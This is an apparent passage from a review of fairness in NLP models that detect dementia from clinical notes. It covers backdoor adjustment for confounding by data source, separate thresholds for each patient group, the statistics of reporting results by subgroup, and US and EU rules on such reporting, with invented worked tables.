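The same problem can arise when a team pools notes from several places. Suppose a training set combines letters from a memory clinic where 60% of patients have dementia with notes from a general practice where 5% do. A model can lower its error by learning to recognise the clinic's letter template, and it will then give high scores to the clinic's healthy patients. Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification*, call this confounding by provenance.

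Researchers tested a remedy on 4,405 social history sections, the part of a note that covers matters such as housing, work and drug use. Of these, 2,528 came from patients with chronic pain at the University of Washington and 1,877 from intensive-care patients in MIMIC-III. The sections recorded drug abuse for 41.1% of the Washington patients and 19.8% of the MIMIC-III patients.

The remedy, called backdoor adjustment, has two steps. In training, a logistic regression receives an extra input that identifies the source of each note. This input can account for the difference in prevalence between the sources, so the regression has less reason to give weight to words that merely reveal the source. When the model scores a new note, it calculates the probability as if the note had come from each source in turn and averages the results:

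P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, z) × P(z)

Here, x is the text, y is the label, z is the source and P(z) is the source's share of the training notes. If each source supplied half of the training notes, a note that would get 0.60 as a Washington note and 0.30 as an intensive-care note scores 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.45. The score doesn't depend on where the note came from, so the method can also score notes from a third hospital.

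The team trained models on 2,000 notes in which drug abuse was 2.5 times as common at Washington, then varied that ratio in test sets of 500 notes. When a larger share of the positive cases came from intensive care than in training, the adjusted models had a higher area under the precision–recall curve than the ordinary ones. The difference was 0.02 to 0.04 for models that recorded which words appeared in a note, and 0.04 to 0.06 for models that used a transformer's representation of the text. When the shift went the other way, the ordinary models were better by 0.01 to 0.02, because the clue about the source had become even more useful.

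Adjustment therefore lowers performance a little if the difference between the hospitals persists or grows, and raises it by more if the difference shrinks or reverses. Ding and colleagues chose drug abuse because its prevalence differed most between the two sources, so the test was favourable to adjustment. A dementia team that pools memory-clinic and primary-care notes could face a larger difference, as in the invented example, and could run the same test by varying the share of cases from each setting.

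### A threshold for each group

All of these methods change how the model is built, but a health system that buys a finished model can usually change only the threshold. Suppose a model scores 1,000 patients aged 75 or over, 200 of whom have dementia, and 1,000 younger patients, 50 of whom have it. The table compares three policies.

| | One threshold of 0.50 | Threshold of 0.30 under 75 | Equal sensitivity, same number of flags |
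|---|---|---|---|
| Cases found, 75 and over | 160 of 200 | 160 of 200 | 140 of 200 |
| Cases found, under 75 | 25 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 35 of 50 |
| False flags, 75 and over | 80 | 80 | 40 |
| False flags, under 75 | 19 | 95 | 69 |
| Total flags | 284 | 375 | 284 |
| Total cases found | 185 | 200 | 175 |

With one threshold for both groups, sensitivity is 80% for older patients and 50% for younger ones. Lowering the younger group's threshold to 0.30 raises its sensitivity to 80% and finds 15 more cases. It also adds 76 false flags, so the clinic needs about six more appointments for each extra case. The false positive rate becomes 10% in both groups, but the PPV is 67% for older patients and 30% for younger ones. The impossibility results show that PPV must differ when groups have equal error rates but different prevalence.

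If the clinic has only 284 appointments, it has to raise the threshold for older patients to make room for more younger ones. Both groups then have a sensitivity of 70%. The clinic detects dementia in ten more younger patients and 20 fewer older ones, ten fewer in total. Whether this is fairer depends on how much more an early diagnosis is worth to a younger person, who may still be working or raising children.

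The main legal objection to separate thresholds is that they treat people differently because of a protected trait. In the United States, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bars federally funded health programmes from discriminating by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. If a clinic invited men who scored at least 0.30 but only women who scored at least 0.50, a woman who scored 0.40 could reasonably ask why she was not invited when a man with the same score would be.

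There is also a medical precedent for caution. Liu and colleagues cite a formula for kidney function that included an adjustment for Black patients. The adjustment produced higher estimates for them than for White patients and so delayed their referrals for transplants.

One reply is that a single threshold also has unequal effects, and that a patient whom the model misses gains little from having the same threshold as everyone else. Purpose also matters, since the kidney formula kept people from care, while the wider cut-off for Black patients in the eRADAR trial offered more of them a visit. Age is probably the easiest trait to justify using, because health systems already use it to decide whom to invite for many kinds of screening. A clinic can also avoid protected traits by basing thresholds on something that directly limits the model, such as the number of notes. A lower threshold for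 patients with few notes would address the likely cause of Decipher-AI's gap between neighbourhoods without using address or race.

The practical objections to separate thresholds are harder to answer. A sensitivity of 80% measured on 50 younger cases has a 95% interval from about 67% to 89%, so thresholds that seem to equalise the groups may not do so next year. The clinic must also know which group each patient belongs to, and at Stanford race was missing for up to 23% of patients. If the clinic tunes its thresholds against diagnosis codes, they will reflect any difference between groups in how often doctors record dementia. Reading a random sample of charts from each group would give better thresholds, but the clinic would have to read about 1,000 charts of younger patients to find 50 cases. Changing the threshold also can't improve how well the model ranks patients. If the notes of one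 group contain less information, a lower threshold finds more of its cases only by flagging more patients who don't have dementia.

### Local retraining and separate models

A health system that adopts a model from elsewhere can start by recalibrating it. If only the prevalence differs, this requires just an estimate of local prevalence. Moving from a prevalence of 30% to one of 5% multiplies the odds of dementia by (5 ÷ 95) ÷ (30 ÷ 70), or about 0.12. A predicted risk of 77%, or odds of about 3.4 to 1, therefore becomes odds of 0.42 to 1, or a risk of 30%. This matches the true PPV for the group with 5% prevalence in the earlier example. The correction fails if doctors write their notes differently or if patients are at a different stage of disease.

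Retraining on local notes can help with differences in wording, but it needs many more labels and can teach the model local faults, such as the coding habits in the earlier example of two clinics. The Boston study of two hospitals found no clear evidence that local notes help. Banda and colleagues recommend federated learning, in which each hospital trains a shared model on its own patients and sends back only the changes to the model, so the hospitals don't pool their records. A small clinic would benefit from other hospitals' cases, but the shared model could still learn to recognise each hospital's style, so the team might need backdoor adjustment as well.

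Another option is to train a separate model for each group. The study of Black and White veterans showed that such models can find undiagnosed dementia, but it did not compare them with a single model. The Stanford results give little reason to expect a large benefit for dementia, at least with coded data, because the performance of models trained on one racial group varied by less than 8% on the others.

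Separate models are also least practical for the groups with the fewest patients. Stanford had about 46 Native American patients with dementia, and only about 34 remained for training after the team set aside a quarter of the data. The model trained on this group had the largest variation in sensitivity. Banda and colleagues warn that correcting a gap within one model can make that model worse for every group, and suggest that human review of the model's output may sometimes be a better safeguard.

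## What studies report about subgroups and what the rules require

A hospital needs to know which patients a model works badly for before it can choose a remedy, but few papers on dementia detection include this information, although most describe their patients. Shankar and colleagues reviewed 18 studies of clinical notes and could give the share of women for 17 of them and a breakdown by race or ethnicity for 13. They found that few of the 18 had assessed performance across such groups, but they give no exact number.

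Other reviews report similar findings. Osman, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *The use of natural language processing for the identification of ageing syndromes*, list results for six dementia studies. Two gave the patients' age and sex, none gave ethnicity, and none included an external test. Rahman, Guellil and colleagues (2026), in *Natural language processing for geriatric syndromes*, reviewed 65 studies of conditions common in old age, 28 of them on dementia. Of the 65, 45 stated the share of women, 43 stated the mean age, and 11 did not give the number of patients. Neither review counts the studies with results by subgroup. Mehta, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Dementia Assessment and Management*, found some assessment of bias in 10 of 35 studies, but more than half of the 35 used speech. Some papers appear in more than one review, so adding these counts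 together would be misleading.

A handful of the note-reading models described earlier have results by group. The audit of Decipher-AI covers age, sex, race and neighbourhood, and the veterans' keyword model has results by age, sex and race. Leng and colleagues compared men with women, Shao and colleagues compared Black with White veterans, and Wei and colleagues compared two hospitals. Other studies usually report only a pooled figure, which can hide a large gap between groups.

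Comparisons between care settings are weaker still. Shankar and colleagues conclude that studies in primary care generally had lower sensitivity but high specificity, and cite a Canadian model with a sensitivity of 0.72 and a specificity of 0.998. But the studies they compared also differed in their models, patients and reference labels. To isolate the effect of the setting, a team would have to run one model in several settings, with the same kind of label in each.

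Fairness research in other parts of medicine has a different gap in that it often leaves out age. Liu and colleagues reviewed 272 papers and found that 153 examined sex or gender and 131 examined race or ethnicity, but only 85 examined age. This omission matters because both audits that compared age groups in dementia models that read clinical notes found worse performance in younger patients.

### Why the figures are missing

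Privacy restrictions can prevent a team from comparing groups. *Geriatric syndromes extraction from discharge summaries* (Guellil, Andres and colleagues, 2026) describes a data set of 2,040 summaries from hospitals in and around Edinburgh, in which two clinicians marked mentions of 12 conditions, including dementia, falls and delirium. The summaries came from 200 patients, selected so that 100 were in their seventies and 100 were 80 or over. The organisations that control the data did not allow the team to link summaries to patients, because of the risk that someone could be identified. The team therefore could not tell which summaries belonged to which age band, and could not compare the two.

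The restriction also made the overall results less reliable. The team had about ten summaries per patient but no way to group them, so it had to split the data by document. Summaries of the same person could end up in both the training and test sets, which tends to make a model look better than it is.

Other studies record patients' traits but include too few patients to compare subgroups well. *Explainable machine learning for predicting longitudinal dementia status* (Ghiasi, Falck and colleagues, 2026) used brain scans and clinical data, but no clinical notes, from a public dataset of 150 people. Its test set had 15 women with 35 visits in total and 15 men with 41. One of its two best models correctly classified 25 of the women's visits (71%) and 24 of the men's (59%).

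The gap of 13 percentage points is not statistically significant in a standard test that treats every visit as independent (p ≈ 0.23). Visits by the same person tend to resemble each other, so the evidence for a gap is even weaker than that. The direction of the gap also depends on the measure, since the same model had a higher AUC for men (0.90) than for women (0.83). Ghiasi and colleagues advise caution because the sample is small, and they note that most earlier studies of this data set did not report results by sex.

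### How many cases an estimate needs

The precision of a sensitivity estimate depends on the number of people with dementia in the group, not on the number of other patients. The table uses the Wilson interval, which expresses the uncertainty of a proportion and works better in small samples than the usual formula. For example, if a model finds 20 out of 20 cases, the usual formula gives an interval from 1.00 to 1.00, as if there were no uncertainty, while the Wilson interval runs from 0.84 to 1.00.

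| People with dementia in the group | 95% interval for a sensitivity of 0.80 | Patients needed at 2% prevalence | Patients needed at 10% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.58 to 0.92 | 1,000 | 200 |
| 100 | 0.71 to 0.87 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| 400 | 0.76 to 0.84 | 20,000 | 4,000 |

If a model's sensitivity is 0.80 when measured on 20 cases, it could miss anywhere from one in twelve to two in five people with dementia. Halving the width of this interval takes about four times as many cases. The 2% column is close to the national survey's estimate for Americans aged 65 to 74, so even a large practice may have too few cases in this age group to estimate sensitivity usefully.

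Specificity, unlike sensitivity, is estimated from people without dementia, so the estimate is imprecise when a group has few of them. A group of 1,000 people with 20 cases has 980 people without dementia, so its specificity estimate will be precise. In a memory clinic, healthy patients are scarce, as Leng and colleagues found.

Subgroups defined by several traits can contain very few cases. If a test set includes 1,000 people with dementia, 5% of them are under 65, and 60% of those under 65 are women, it has only 30 women under 65 with dementia. A sensitivity of 0.80 in this group would have a confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.90. If the 30 women were split evenly among three care settings, each setting would have ten, and the interval for the same sensitivity would widen to 0.49 to 0.94. Two sexes, four age bands, five racial groups and three settings make 120 combinations, with an average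 of about eight cases each.

Small groups also produce false alarms about fairness. If a model has a true sensitivity of 0.80 in each of ten groups of 20 cases, the lowest observed sensitivity will typically be about 0.65. A team that checks many groups and reports the worst will therefore usually overstate the problem.

The team can correct for the number of comparisons, but this takes more data. If it makes ten comparisons and uses the simplest correction, which divides the significance level by ten, it needs about 490 cases in each group, instead of about 290, to tell a sensitivity of 0.80 from one of 0.70.

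A statistical model that moves each group's figure towards the overall average, by more when the group is small, reduces false alarms about gaps between groups without a significance test. For example, a group in which the classifier found 12 of 20 cases (0.60) might get an estimate of 0.73 if the overall sensitivity is 0.80. The drawback is that a small group that is badly served will look better than it should. A sensible compromise is to name in advance a few comparisons where there is reason to expect a gap, such as age band and sex, and to label everything else exploratory. The raw counts should appear beside any adjusted figure.

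### What a useful report contains

Osman and colleagues found that many studies omitted sensitivity or specificity, and often the counts behind them. Readers can work out every measure that depends on a threshold from those counts. The table shows invented results for a classifier that was tested on 3,000 patients and flags anyone with a score of 0.40 or more. Brackets contain 95% intervals.

| Age | With / without dementia | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV | Average predicted risk | Observed rate |
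|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 to 74 | 50 / 950 | 0.60 (0.46–0.72) | 0.96 (0.95–0.97) | 0.44 (0.33–0.56) | 8% | 5% (4–7) |
| 75 to 84 | 200 / 800 | 0.80 (0.74–0.85) | 0.90 (0.88–0.92) | 0.67 (0.60–0.72) | 21% | 20% (18–23) |
| 85 and over | 400 / 600 | 0.90 (0.87–0.93) | 0.80 (0.77–0.83) | 0.75 (0.71–0.79) | 38% | 40% (37–43) |
| All | 650 / 2,350 | 0.85 (0.82–0.87) | 0.90 (0.89–0.91) | 0.70 (0.67–0.73) | 22% | 22% (20–23) |

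The bottom row looks good, and its average predicted risk matches the observed rate. The top row is much worse. The classifier misses 20 of the 50 younger people with dementia, and chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because the whole interval lies below that of the next age band. It also overestimates the risk of younger patients by more than half. This error isn't visible in the total because the classifier slightly underestimates the risk of the oldest patients.

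The figures have to come from the threshold that clinics will use, because an AUC does not show how many cases a model finds at that threshold. Shankar and colleagues describe a model for detecting MCI in primary care that had a specificity of 0.997 and a sensitivity of 0.017 at its threshold, so it found about two of every 100 people with MCI.

A real report would also have rows for sex, race or ethnicity, and care setting. It also needs to describe the patients studied, so that readers can see how much those patients differ from their own. The last column below is for an invented general practice that is considering using the classifier.

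| | Training patients | Test patients | The practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 12,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Aged 65 to 74 | 15% | 33% | 60% |
| Aged 75 to 84 | 35% | 33% | 30% |
| Aged 85 and over | 50% | 33% | 10% |
| With dementia | 50% | 22% | 8% |
| Early disease, among those with dementia | 20% | 45% | unknown |
| Notes from primary care | 10% | 60% | 100% |
| Source of labels | Diagnosis codes | Chart review | – |

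The comparison suggests that the classifier does badly for younger patients because it had few of them to learn from and most of its training notes came from hospitals and specialists. The row on labels matters because a chart review, unlike a list of codes, can count test patients whose dementia has no code.

### Applying the report to another clinic

The practice can estimate how the classifier would perform on its own patients. For each age band, it multiplies the number of patients with dementia by the sensitivity, and the number without dementia by the false positive rate. The Boston team used the same kind of weighting to estimate an error rate for ordinary patients.

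| Age | Patients | With dementia | Correct flags | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 to 74 | 600 | 20 | 20 × 0.60 = 12 | 580 × 0.04 = 23 |
| 75 to 84 | 300 | 30 | 30 × 0.80 = 24 | 270 × 0.10 = 27 |
| 85 and over | 100 | 30 | 30 × 0.90 = 27 | 70 × 0.20 = 14 |
| All | 1,000 | 80 | 63 | 64 |

The classifier would find 63 of the 80 people with dementia, a sensitivity of 0.79 compared with 0.85 in the published test. Specificity would rise from 0.90 to 0.93 because the classifier seldom flags younger people without dementia. The PPV would fall from 0.70 to 0.50, so about half of the practice's 127 flags would be false alarms. The published PPVs can't be used for this calculation because they depend on prevalence.

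The interval for sensitivity in the youngest band runs from 0.46 to 0.72, so the classifier might find between 9 and 14 of the 20 younger cases.

The practice also needs to know how many of its patients have dementia, and its own codes will probably undercount them. If the codes captured only half of the cases in each age band, the same arithmetic would predict a PPV of 0.31, and the practice might reject a tool when half of its flags would have been correct. A prevalence estimate from a survey or a random sample of charts would be better.

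This reweighting corrects only for age. It assumes that a 70-year-old with dementia at the practice is as easy to detect as one in the test set, which will be wrong if the practice's cases are at an earlier stage or its doctors write shorter notes. The reader also can't adjust for age and sex together from separate rows for each, because those rows don't show how the model performs for, say, younger women. The developer has to publish joint counts for the few combinations that matter most. The only way to check the result is to run the classifier on a sample of the practice's own patients.

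### What guidelines and laws ask for

The main guideline for papers on clinical prediction models is TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist that Gary Collins and colleagues published in the *BMJ* in 2024 to replace a 2015 version. It covers models built with machine learning as well as ordinary regression. Under the checklist, researchers should describe any differences between demographic groups in their data and explain whether they assessed the outcome consistently across those groups. They should report performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups, and compare the test patients with the development patients. They should also justify the sample size and describe anything they did to make the model fairer. A paper that followed the checklist fully would contain most of what is in the invented tables. But TRIPOD+AI is voluntary unless a journal requires it, and it sets no minimum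 number of cases and no limit on the size of a gap between groups.

The STANDING Together recommendations on health data sets, published at the end of 2024, are also voluntary. More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed to the 29 recommendations, 18 for those who document data sets and 11 for those who use them. Under the first set, documenters should state plainly who is in the data, who is missing and how the data holders recorded personal traits. Under the second, developers should identify in advance the groups at risk of harm in the intended use, then compare performance across them. The Edinburgh data set shows how the second set can depend on the first, since users cannot compare groups if the documents have no personal traits recorded.

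United States law puts the duty on the organisations that use a tool. A 2024 rule from the Department of Health and Human Services applies Section 1557's ban on discrimination to "patient care decision support tools", which include both software and paper checklists. Since 1 May 2025, federally funded health programmes have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure a protected trait, such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity, in a dispute that did not concern these tools.

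It is debatable how the duty to identify tools applies to a model that reads only notes. Such a model has no separate input for sex or age, but the notes contain many references to both. The general ban on discrimination applies either way, so a hospital would be unwise to rely on the lack of separate inputs. The rule doesn't require a subgroup table or specify a fairness measure or an acceptable gap. A hospital that asks a vendor for results by sex and age and keeps the answer would have some evidence that it made reasonable efforts.

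The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts most of its duties on developers. It classes software as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an outside body's approval. This would probably include a classifier that helps doctors diagnose dementia, but not a program that only counts cases for research. Under Article 10, the data for training and testing a high-risk system must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the groups on whom the system will be used, and reflect the setting of that use. Developers must look for biases that could harm health or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to correct them. Under Article 13, the instructions for use should include, where appropriate, the system's performance for specific groups.

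A developer that trained a model on memory-clinic letters and sold it to general practices would struggle to meet the requirement about setting. The requirement about errors could be harder to apply, because diagnosis codes miss many people with dementia and the Act doesn't define how many wrong labels are too many.

The Act's original timetable applied these duties to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to August 2028 at the latest, and in December it proposed applying the Act to medical devices mainly through existing device law. Developers therefore need to check the current text of both laws for the date and form of the duties.

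### Objections to subgroup reporting

Good labels are expensive because clinicians have to read many charts to find each younger person with dementia. They can read far fewer by sampling more charts from patients with high scores and weighting the results afterwards, as Shao and colleagues did with the veterans. The intervals for rare groups will still be wide.

Five hospitals with 20 younger cases each could also add up their counts of found and missed cases without exchanging any notes. If the model found 80 of the 100, the interval would narrow from 0.58–0.92 to 0.71–0.87. The hospitals should still publish their separate counts, because a total can hide one place where the model fails.

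The extra work is also no reason to leave out results for labels a team already has. Wei and colleagues, for example, could have compared the sexes with a few more lines of analysis.

Linking notes to age, sex and ethnicity makes patients easier to identify, and a published table row covering a single patient could directly reveal who they are. To reduce this risk, the organisation that holds the records can run the model, join the scores to patients' traits within its secure system and release only counts. Guellil and colleagues plan to seek approval for subgroup analysis in the secure environment with safeguards of this kind. Article 10 of the EU AI Act lets developers process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions and only when other data won't do.

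When a report hides small counts, the groups it hides are often the ones most at risk. The report can still name the group and give a range, such as "fewer than 10 cases", so that readers know nobody has shown that the model works for that group. It also has to prevent readers from recovering the number by subtraction. If a table gives 650 cases in total and 645 in the other groups, the hidden group has five.

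Publishing weak comparisons from small samples can do harm if readers take them at face value. Ghiasi and colleagues urge caution in the body of their article, but in the abstract they say only that the models did better for women and that this may indicate bias. A developer who acted on that might adjust the model to help men when there was no real gap.

Leaving the comparison out is also risky, because readers may assume that a model works equally well for everyone. When a group has fewer than, say, 20 cases, it is better to publish the counts and the interval without the percentage. "The model found 7 of 9 men under 65" is harder to overinterpret than "sensitivity 78%", and another team can add its own cases to the counts.
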